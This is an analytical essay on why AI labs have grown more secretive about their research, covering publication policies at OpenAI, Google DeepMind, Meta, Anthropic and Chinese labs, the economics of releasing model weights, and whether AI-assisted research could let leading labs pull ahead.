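Secrecy can set a rival back, and a famous example comes from nuclear physics. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, at Columbia University, wanted to build a reactor. They needed a material that would slow neutrons without absorbing too many, since slow neutrons split uranium more easily. Their measurements showed that graphite, a cheap form of carbon, would work if it was pure enough. Szilard wanted to keep this from Germany. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed not to publish.

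In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons for a reactor. His sample was probably impure. Even a trace of boron, a common impurity in graphite, can absorb enough neutrons to spoil the result. If Bothe had seen the American figure, he would have had good reason to check his own. The German project instead relied on heavy water, which came mainly from one plant in Norway that Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked repeatedly. Germany still had no working reactor when Fermi's graphite reactor started up in Chicago in December 1942, and it never completed one.

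The missing paper may not have mattered much. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, pointed out the problem with boron in 1941, and officials may have decided that pure graphite was too expensive. Germany also spent far less on its project than the United States did.

The secret was also unusually easy to keep. The crucial result was one measurement, few people knew it, and German physicists could not hire those who did. An AI lab has to keep its methods from competitors that run similar experiments and regularly recruit its staff.

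Even in wartime, withholding research could reveal what it was for. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on uranium fission had disappeared from American journals. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too.

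## How have AI labs changed what they publish, and what followed?

Before ChatGPT, the leading AI labs published most of their important methods. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now keep secret how they train their best models, while DeepSeek and several other Chinese labs still publish a great deal. The secretive labs have cited safety and competition as reasons, and their emphasis has shifted over time.

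### OpenAI

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) reported that the founders worried about how much commercial interests guided AI research, even when companies published the results.

In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to powerful AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI released the email in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk. So the promise of openness was partly a way to hire people, which makes sense if scientists accept lower pay in return for being free to publish, as Stern found among biologists.

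In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing in future. The charter did not give competition as a reason.

The first test was GPT-2, in February 2019. OpenAI released a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full weights, the training data and the training code (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It worried that people would use the model to produce spam and fake news. It knew that other groups could rebuild GPT-2, and hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion about what labs should publish.

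The paper gave other groups most of what they needed to replicate the model. It described the network and how OpenAI had collected its training text, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI's policy. He later changed his mind. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University released a full-size copy, which they estimated had cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

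OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November, by which time it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Withholding the weights had delayed a public copy by about six months. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive calls the original worry "misplaced". He is probably right about GPT-2, but the harmless release of a weak model is little evidence of what would happen with stronger ones.

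OpenAI's disclosures shrank with each later model:

| Model | Size | Training data | Method | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, 2018 | 117 million | Named | Described | Released |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 1.5 billion | Described | Described, without training code | Released over nine months |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 175 billion | Main sources and their proportions | Described | Withheld |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Withheld | Two vague categories | Named in outline | Withheld |

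OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, but it explained how it had made the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), by contrast, gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Rivals still learned from the report that scaling up was continuing to work, because OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final error from much smaller training runs.

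Sutskever explained the decision in several ways that spring. He told Fortune (2023) the main reason was competition, and that safety would become a reason as models grew more capable. In an interview with The Verge, quoted in a second Fortune (2023) article, he stressed the danger of very powerful AI and said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he said current models were not yet that capable. Together, his statements suggest that OpenAI hid GPT-4's method mostly for commercial reasons.

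OpenAI still publishes long "system cards" about its models' abilities and risks, along with some safety research. In his 2026 principles, Altman promises to put AI in the hands of as many people as possible, but he does not repeat the old promise to publish research.

### Google DeepMind

Google used to publish very valuable results. In March 2022, DeepMind published its *Chinchilla* study, which showed that labs had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. With the same compute, a model a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times as much text, did better. Any lab that read the paper could immediately start training better models on the same chips.

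ChatGPT came out eight months later, and Google changed its policy soon afterwards. In February 2023 its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that they could publish work only after Google had turned it into products, the Washington Post reported. The effect was visible by May 2023, when Google's report on its PaLM 2 model left out the model's size and the amount of training text. Google's April 2022 paper on the original PaLM had included both, giving the size as 540 billion weights.

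DeepMind's publication rules became stricter still, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Seven current and former researchers described a tougher review process. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine Google releasing the transformer paper now.

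Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites seven anonymous researchers, who said DeepMind also held back results that made Google's models look weak and results that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding such results does little to protect an invention from competitors, but it avoids embarrassment and perhaps a public quarrel. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies.

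A lab that publishes its method in detail but withholds the code may protect little, because a capable group can write the code itself. DeepMind did this with AlphaFold 3, a successor to the protein program that Baker's group had imitated from a talk. It described the method in *Nature* in May 2024 but offered a website with a daily limit instead of the code. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind released the code for academic use in November. By then the start-up Chai Discovery had released a model with similar accuracy, four months after the paper.

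### Meta and Anthropic

Meta stayed open for longer. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) called it the "lone outlier" among the big labs. Meta's July 2024 paper on Llama 3 runs to more than 90 pages and reports 419 unexpected interruptions from hardware and software failures during 54 days of training. Other labs could use such figures to plan their own large training runs.

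Meta began publishing less in 2025. Llama 4 came out that April with a blog post and a model card but no comparable paper. In July Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. That autumn The Information reported that Meta's research lab had added another round of review before publication, which upset some of its scientists. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. Llama had already fallen behind competing models when Meta became less open, so the company was not protecting a lead.

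In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. A year later, Albergotti reported that Anthropic was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back its capabilities findings "for competitive purposes". Both motives lead to withholding capabilities research, so outsiders can't tell which matters more.

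The line between safety research and research that makes models more useful isn't sharp either. In December 2022 Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, a way of training a model to follow written principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and a model also judges which of two answers is better. Anthropic presented the method as safety research, but it also replaces a lot of paid human labelling, and any lab can use it to make a more useful chatbot.

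### Labs that still publish their methods

DeepSeek continued to publish after R1 made it famous. In February 2025 it spent a week releasing the software that keeps its chips busy, and in September *Nature* published a revised, peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage and that the company loses little by publishing. He also said engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work.

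Other Chinese labs have published similar reports. Moonshot explained how it changed a training algorithm so that Kimi K2 could train on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the error. MiniMax wrote that the reinforcement learning for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 chips, which cost about $535,000 to rent. These reports are much more useful to a competitor than a system card, but they say little about the training data. Some labs also now disclose less about their largest models, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

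Thinking Machines Lab started a research blog in September 2025. Its first article explained why a language model can give different answers to the same question even when set to always choose the most likely token. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group slightly changes the rounding in its arithmetic. The researchers asked one model the same question 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. After they changed the software, all 1,000 answers were identical.

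A later article from Thinking Machines showed when a customer can adapt a model by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The company sells a service that does this, so the research also advertises its product. The company discloses less about Inkling's training data.

Companies outside the top group have made similar choices. Hemmadi (2024), in *Publish or profit*, reports that ServiceNow, a business software company, tends not to publish work that is about to go into its products. When it does publish such work, it replaces its private data with public data. Cohere, a Canadian start-up, released a model for 101 languages together with its training data, but withheld some of the data and improvements used in its commercial models.

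Small companies have little profit to lose by publishing, but Richard Socher, the head of You.com, told Hemmadi that publishing makes sense for a start-up only once it is profitable. Writing papers also takes time that a small team may not have.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile, scores large AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. The questions and the list of companies changed between editions, and many of the questions cover matters, such as working conditions, that would not help a rival build a model. Still, the latest drop fits the record of the individual labs.

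### How much do AI start-ups publish?

In July 2026 a preprint called *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups* counted the papers published by AI "unicorns", which are private start-ups worth at least $1 billion. About half of these companies had published nothing. Citations were concentrated among a few companies. OpenAI had the most, followed by the Chinese image-recognition company Megvii, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the driverless-car company Waymo. Anthropic came seventh.

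Citations build up over many years, so a ranking by total citations reflects how open a company used to be. OpenAI ranks first despite the record above because most of its best-known papers date from before GPT-4.

The sample also leaves out Google and Meta, which are not start-ups, and includes many companies that build products on other firms' models and may have no research to hide. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, told *Science* that the results reflect commercial incentives, since advancing science isn't a company's job. John Ioannidis of Stanford had already found a similar pattern in health care, where only 34 of 425 papers from highly valued start-ups were highly cited, according to MedCity News.

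A more serious objection to counting papers is that much AI research no longer appears in them. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces a blog for safety work that is "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper". Thinking Machines and Anthropic also publish much of their research on their own websites. The count leaves out system cards too. This missing material varies in value. A blog post can contain a complete experiment, while a system card usually reports how a finished model behaves but not how the lab trained it.

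### Did DeepMind's rules drive researchers away?

If scientists value the freedom to publish, a lab that takes it away should find it harder to keep them. Google DeepMind has lost many well-known researchers since 2025. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's shares fell by more than 5% the following Monday. In August, Jeff Dean and three colleagues left to start a company.

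Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, published figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies from public information:

| Lab | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 12 in spring 2023, about 2 in summer 2026 | 27% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | |
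| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 152% |

DeepMind's share of such hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules.

The ratio of hires to departures depends heavily on how fast a lab is growing. Suppose a lab starts the year with 100 researchers, grows by 152% and hires 22 people for each one who leaves. It must have hired about 159 people and lost about 7. If a second lab also starts with 100 and loses 7 but grows by only 27%, it hires 34, so its ratio is only about 5 even though it keeps its staff just as well. DeepMind's ratio of 2 is still low, but differences in growth could explain most of the gap between it and Anthropic.

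DeepMind's starting point of 12 may also be too high. Google merged its Brain team into DeepMind in April 2023, the first month of the quarter that Zeki used. Any Brain researchers who changed their employer to DeepMind in their online profiles would have looked like new hires unless Zeki corrected for the merger.

The regional figures partly reflect other companies' expansion. Mistral did not exist at the beginning of 2023, and Anthropic was only starting to hire in Europe. If hiring in the region grew by 23% a year, the rate Zeki gives for the whole sector, DeepMind could have hired only about 30% fewer people and still seen its share fall from 49% to 18.6%.

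Five current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons why people left, including large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. A former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly "asked to build products for Google". Publication rules could be part of that complaint, but they came at the same time as the change in the work. DeepMind had also moved most of the original AlphaFold researchers to other projects.

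Some of the departures are less unusual than they sound. Thirteen of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold 2 paper have left DeepMind in the five years since, or about 11% a year, which is similar to the rate at many technology companies. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) also describes the June exits as part of a flurry of departures at several major labs.

The publication rules were probably not the main reason people left DeepMind, since few seem to have moved for more freedom to publish. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, which withholds its training methods, 14% went to OpenAI, and 21% went to Meta, which was becoming less open. Anthropic does let its researchers publish on safety and on how models work inside, so the move may have given some people more freedom. But it would not have helped a researcher who wanted to publish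 a better way to train large models.

DeepMind's publication rules may well have pushed some scientists to leave. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare departures among researchers whose papers DeepMind delayed with departures among similarly paid colleagues whose papers it didn't delay, before and after the rules changed. Nobody has published such a comparison.

### Did closing up preserve anyone's lead?

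GPT-4 is the best evidence that secrecy protects a lead. OpenAI hid its method, and no rival clearly matched GPT-4 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus almost a year later. Chinese labs took fourteen months to match GPT-4. But the secret lasted only until July 2023, four months after the release, when SemiAnalysis published what it said were the model's size, internal structure and amount of training data. OpenAI has never confirmed the details. Competitors who believed them still had to get the chips and train a model of that size, which probably took most of the remaining time.

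OpenAI was at least as secretive about o1, but DeepSeek already had a strong base model and matched o1 in 130 days. Secrecy seems to protect a lead for longer when an imitator also needs a very expensive training run.

In 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm, told Hemmadi that open language models were fairly close to closed ones, but that closed models were far ahead among those that also handle images and sound. She said labs had developed language models while they were still publishing, and the others after they had become secretive. This suggests that publication helped open models keep up, though models that handle images and sound also need different training data, which is often harder to get. The gap had narrowed for some tasks by January 2025, when Alibaba released an open model that, in the company's own tests, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o at reading documents and diagrams.

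Leading American labs disclosed much less in 2026 than in 2022, but across the industry as a whole, followers' lag has hardly changed. The best open-weight models were on average only about a month further behind in early 2026 than in 2023–2025. By then, followers could also learn from other sources, including the outputs of the leading labs' models and papers from Chinese labs. One lab's secrecy does little to hold followers back if another lab discovers the same thing and publishes it, as DeepSeek did with its method for training models to reason.

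Google had already lost its lead in language models when it introduced stricter publication rules, so the rules can't have preserved that lead. Its chips and money explain its later recovery at least as well as secrecy does, since a six-month embargo would probably put a follower no more than three or four months further behind.

OpenAI's secrecy did not stop Anthropic from passing it in revenue either. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI two years before the secrecy began.

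## Whom does the release of model weights help?

With R1, DeepSeek gave away two separate things. Its paper taught other labs how to train a model to reason, and its weights let anyone run a model that already could. A lab can also release one without the other. DeepMind at first published only AlphaFold 3's method, while many labs post weights and say very little about how they made them. The two choices help different people:

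| | A published method | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| A business that uses AI | Nothing it can use directly | A model to run itself or rent from any host |
| A cloud company | Little | A product to sell |
| A start-up that builds on models | Sometimes a way to adapt one | A model to adapt and put into its product |
| A rival lab | A technique for its next model | A design to inspect and answers to train on |

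Weights alone don't show a rival how to make the next generation of models. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases by September 2026. None included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

### Kimi K3

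Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 17 July 2026. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol above it at launch.

Three days later Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing capacity for everyone who wanted K3 (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). It had been short of capacity before. After an earlier model came out, some business customers offered to commit to spending tens of millions of dollars to get priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026).

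On 27 July Moonshot released K3's weights, along with a technical report and some of its training software. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, had told Krywko that releasing the weights would let K3 run on all the computers other companies had already bought. US export controls limit the chips Chinese labs can get, which makes releasing weights more attractive to them.

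Few customers can run K3 on their own machines. NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens* puts the minimum at 64 chips. Renting that many at $2 an hour each, the rate DeepSeek assumed for R1's training, would cost about $1.1 million a year. Most customers therefore have to rent K3 from a host, and Moonshot wants a share of what the hosts earn. Its licence requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million in any 12 months, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*. Businesses that run K3 only for internal use are exempt.

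Moonshot has signed revenue-sharing agreements with smaller platforms. In August it was also negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* describes the talks as early-stage, with no agreement yet on how to split revenue or check usage. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* reports a political risk as well, since the US Treasury Secretary had suggested blacklisting Moonshot.

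A 30% share of a cloud company's sales could be nearly as good for Moonshot as selling the service directly. Suppose running K3 costs $60 for every $100 of sales. Moonshot keeps $40 if it serves the customer itself and $30 if a cloud company does, but then it needs no chips. If it would otherwise have to turn the customer away, it gets $30 instead of nothing.

Moonshot's run rate passed $100 million in early March. According to 杨's *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, it passed $300 million in June and $1 billion in August, and the company was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year. It is hard to say how much of this growth came from releasing the weights. The run rate had already tripled between March and June, and demand for K3 exceeded Moonshot's capacity a week before anyone could download it. About 70% of revenue came from businesses that paid to query its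 models, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026). K3's quality and price probably mattered more than its openness, though the promise of weights may have persuaded some customers to try it.

### Did free weights bring prices down?

K3 cost much less than the leading American models but more than other Chinese ones. By September the best open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index, at 30% of the price, according to Mozilla figures reported by Tom's Hardware.

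Free weights should lower prices, because if several companies can host the same model, none of them can charge much more than it costs to run, plus whatever they owe its maker. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* that Mozilla gives open models much of the credit for a 50-fold fall in the price of GPT-4-level performance over three years, from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens. But that is only about 3.7-fold a year, slower than most estimates of how fast training methods improve. Better methods alone could have lowered costs that much, with competition from both open and closed models making sellers pass the savings on.

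K3's own effect is even less clear. OpenAI cut its prices two months after K3 came out, but it was also losing ground to Anthropic. Other Chinese labs were the first to suffer visibly. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai's shares fell by 28% and MiniMax's by 16%, according to TMTPost's *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达*. Both sold models that were slightly weaker than K3, so they had more to fear from it than Anthropic did.

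### Was each releaser ahead or behind?

| Release | Position of the releaser | Weights | Main way it earns money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 71 days behind | Open, with limits for the largest companies | Advertising |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, August 2025 | At the frontier with other models | Open | Access to its stronger models |
| Meta's Muse Spark, April 2026 | About two months behind | Closed | Advertising |
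| Moonshot's Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days behind | Open, but large hosts need an agreement | Access to its models |
| Amazon's Ergo | 177 days behind on 3 December 2026 | Open | Retail and cloud computing |

None of these firms released the weights of the best model of its day. But firms that are behind don't always release their weights. Meta was behind when it released Llama's weights, and it was also behind when it kept Muse Spark's weights closed.

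By 2026 Meta had more to lose from releasing model weights than it had in 2024. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving Llama away did not reduce its revenue. Meta was also the best-known maker of open models and could hope that developers would build on its designs. By February 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models had overtaken Llama on Hugging Face, with 942 million downloads against 476 million, according to Carey (2026) in *Mozilla Report*. Two months later Meta offered Muse Spark through its own apps and a paid API, which lets other companies' software use the model. It did not offer the weights as a free download, which would have competed with the API.

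Meta stopped releasing its model weights but did not get ahead of the open labs. In October, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored higher than Meta's newer Muse Wonder on Artificial Analysis's index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

OpenAI risked much less by releasing gpt-oss than a lab does by giving away its best model. It released the two gpt-oss models in the same week as the much stronger GPT-5, so customers who wanted the best model still had to pay. The gpt-oss licence is more permissive than K3's because it lets any company host the models and keep all the revenue. OpenAI could offer these terms because gpt-oss wasn't its main product. The release helped customers that must keep their data on their own machines, and gave them an American alternative to Chinese models.

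A model as far behind as Amazon's Ergo is hard to sell for a high price, but Amazon also rents out computers. It can earn money when customers run Ergo in its data centres, as Nvidia does when free models increase demand for chips. This is a likely motive for releasing the weights, but it is not documented.

### A model of how open to be

A developer can choose a level of openness between complete secrecy and giving everything away. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) treats that level as something a developer chooses together with its price.

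Xu and colleagues' model has two periods. In the first, an incumbent developer sells access to the only AI model available. It chooses a fee w, which can be high or low, and a level of openness η, between zero and some maximum. Openness includes weights, documentation, tools and anything else that makes the AI model easier to adapt. A customer, called the deployer, turns the AI model into a product such as an office assistant. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing AI model, and the deployer chooses between the two.

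The deployer decides on a quality Q for its product, and use of the product rises in line with quality. It earns θ per unit of use, pays the fee, and spends more on adaptation the better it wants the product to be. Its profit in the first period is

(θ − w)Q − cQ² / (1 + η)

where c sets how expensive adaptation is. The deployer does best with

Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c

so a lower fee and greater openness both lead to a better product and more use.

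In the second period, two things make adaptation cheaper. If the deployer stays, its costs fall by a factor of 1 + kQ₁, where Q₁ is its use in the first period and k is how much it learns from that use. Its staff know the AI model's faults by then and have built their tests around it. If the deployer switches, that experience is worthless, but the incumbent's public tools and documents still help with the entrant's AI model, and costs fall by a factor of 1 + η₁, where η₁ is the incumbent's openness in the first period. Both developers charge the low fee and open up fully in the second period, because there is no later competition to worry about. The deployer therefore stays if

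kQ₁ ≥ η₁

The incumbent has three sensible strategies. Under *Harvest*, it charges the high fee, opens fully and lets the deployer leave in the second period. Under *Defend*, it also charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the deployer. Under *Dominate*, it charges the low fee, which brings in so much use and learning that the deployer stays even though the incumbent is fairly open.

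Xu and colleagues illustrate this with θ = 5, c = 1, a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. With those numbers, the incumbent's total profit over the two periods is:

| Strength of learning (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.8** | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | **7.9** | 7.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.26 | 7.8 | 8.8 | **9.5** | 1.41 |

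The incumbent's openness falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. When learning is weak, the incumbent could keep the deployer at the high fee only by disclosing almost nothing. It would then lose more than half of its first-period sales, so it earns more by making those sales than by keeping the deployer. At a learning strength of 0.20, the deployer's future fees are worth slightly more than the lost sales, so the incumbent cuts its openness from 1.5 to 0.33. At 0.26, the low fee more than doubles first-period use compared with Defend, and the deployer learns so much that the incumbent can keep it while disclosing almost everything.

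### How compulsory openness can backfire

Suppose a government requires full openness when k is 0.26. The incumbent can no longer keep the deployer by charging a low fee in the first period, so it has no reason to charge one. It switches from Dominate to Harvest and raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. First-period use drops from 5.4 to 3.1. In the second period, the deployer benefits from the extra disclosure, but use rises only from 13.6 to 14.1. The total benefit to the two developers, the deployer and its users falls by about 3%, an outcome Xu and colleagues call an *openness trap*.

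The trap is narrow in this example, since the rule does harm only if k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value for which the analysis holds. At k = 0.25 the incumbent would also choose Dominate, but the same rule would raise the total benefit by about 6%. If the incumbent would otherwise have chosen Defend, compulsory openness always helps. The trap can also disappear when experience with one AI model is partly useful for another, which seems likely for much of what engineers learn.

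Subsidies for customers can backfire in a similar way, because the incumbent sometimes responds by raising its fee by more than the subsidy and disclosing less.

The model makes several strong assumptions. The two AI models are about equally capable, and neither developer does research to improve its own. The entrant always arrives and always charges the low fee. The deployer considers only its profit in the current period, so it never holds back in the first period to avoid becoming dependent. It assumes the incumbent is the only seller of access to its own AI model, but in practice dozens of hosts can offer a popular open-weight model and undercut its developer.

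Most importantly for the race between labs, openness in the model only lowers the customer's cost of adapting a rival's AI model and doesn't help the rival build one. If it did, as DeepSeek's papers helped Moonshot, openness would hurt the incumbent more, and the incumbent would probably disclose less. That may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best AI models closed even to customers who could switch easily, for whom the model would predict Harvest and full openness. Another is that a developer with a clearly better AI model can charge more for it as long as nobody else can host it.

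### A third of the work for four percent of the money?

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, wrote in July 2026 that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the money (*Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*). Mozilla gave the same figures when it announced its report on open-source AI.

The 4% comes from a study by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who used data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can query many companies' models. From May to September 2025, open models had about 20% of the use and 4% of the revenue, according to Nagle's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025). The "third" is open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025, according to Shrivastava. Krikorian therefore compares revenue from one period with usage from a later one, when open models had become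 more popular. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, which draws on the same Mozilla report, pairs the 4% with 20%.

A short calculation gives a more consistent figure. If open models have a share s of all tokens, and closed models cost p times as much per token, the open models' share of revenue is

s / (s + p(1 − s))

Nagle found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones. At that ratio, a 20% share of usage gives open models the expected 4% of revenue, and a one-third share gives them almost 8%. By mid-2026, Chinese open models alone had more than half of OpenRouter's usage, according to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. If the price ratio had stayed the same, a half share of usage would bring in about 14% of revenue.

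These figures cover only part of the market. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of what companies spend on querying models, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that it attracts people who are more willing to use open models. Large companies often buy directly from a lab or a cloud company. But OpenRouter also can't count businesses that run open models on their own machines. That usage may be heavy, and the model's maker earns nothing from it.

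Counting tokens rather than requests also raises open models' share of traffic, because developers use these models for long coding jobs. Shrivastava reports that Google alone had 28.7% of OpenRouter's requests in June 2026, and that Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 20%.

Even after these corrections, open models account for a much smaller share of spending than of usage, at least on OpenRouter, and part of that spending goes to the companies that host the models instead of the labs that trained them.

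### Open weights as a challenger's weapon

The difference between usage and revenue is mostly a gain for customers. It can also help a challenger, because lower prices hurt the leaders far more than they hurt a small lab. If competition from open models forced Anthropic to cut its prices by 10%, and customers bought no more, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion in revenue a quarter at its recent level of sales. Moonshot's annualized revenue in August was only slightly over $1 billion.

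Releasing weights also reassures customers who worry about losing access to a model. In June 2026, a US export-control order made two of Anthropic's models unavailable for about 20 days, and the businesses using them could do nothing about it. Customers who have already downloaded a model's weights can keep using them. A young Chinese lab can offer this protection to foreign customers, who may have little reason to trust it.

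A challenger can also earn money from a model before giving it away. Moonshot sold access to K3 for ten days before releasing the weights. It announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and posted the weights twelve days later (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The head start is short, but the most eager customers may sign up during it.

Still, many companies find open models hard to use. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had used them in a finished product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. A challenger that gives away its weights may therefore reach many developers without reaching the businesses that pay most.

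### Can open weights pay for a place at the frontier?

So far, Moonshot's income has been much too small to pay for computing on Anthropic's scale. Its target of $2 billion a year would cover less than three weeks of Anthropic's computing at the rate of July to September 2026. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that Moonshot filed confidentially in September for a Hong Kong listing that would raise about $3 billion. That would cover about four more weeks. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, says the plan to list in Shanghai as well partly reflects the lab's need for cash.

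Moonshot doesn't need Anthropic's budget to stay a few months behind, and investors have been willing to pay for growth, valuing the company at $50 billion in a September funding round. But they will presumably want profits eventually, and taking the lead would cost much more.

Moonshot would not necessarily earn more if it kept its weights closed. Nagle and Yue found that developers often chose closed models even when an open one was better and cheaper. Nagle suggests that these developers were used to their existing model, trusted well-known companies more, wanted a contract that protected them if something went wrong, or were wary of Chinese labs. A closed K3 would have had nearly all the same problems, and no other company could have served it to the customers Moonshot turned away. The fair comparison is with a closed lab equally far behind, and Inflection's closed model earned almost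 nothing.

Releasing weights may therefore be the best choice for a lab in Moonshot's position and still not bring in enough money for it to reach the frontier. If the lab got there anyway, perhaps with investors' money, it would have a stronger reason to stop giving away its best models, because customers would pay more for access and each free copy would cost it more in lost sales.

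## Could leaders pull out of reach?

Followers have stayed within months of the leading labs since 2023, even with far less compute. That could change if AI models take over much of the work of AI research. The argument has three steps:

1. A leading lab uses its best model for research, such as writing code, running experiments and checking results.
2. Research speeds up, so the next model arrives sooner, and that model is a better researcher.
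3. The lab keeps each new model to itself for some months. Until it is on sale, rivals can't use it for their own research or train on its answers.

The end point of this process would be models that design their successors without human help, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said in June 2026 that this had not happened and was not inevitable. But even partial automation could help a leader a lot if its rivals had nothing similar.

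### How much does AI speed up research?

By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and engineers were producing about eight times as much code as before 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the effect on a researcher's total output as

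U = M^β

Here M is the factor by which the amount of code increases, and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend writing it. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, each researcher gets 2.8 times as much done. But experiments also need compute, which AI doesn't increase. If labour has an exponent of 0.55, as in Tadepalli's model of research, research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55).

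AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. In a small 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task, although the margin of error was wide. After correcting for this, the increase in useful code is only 4.4-fold, and by the same formulas research is about 1.5 times as fast.

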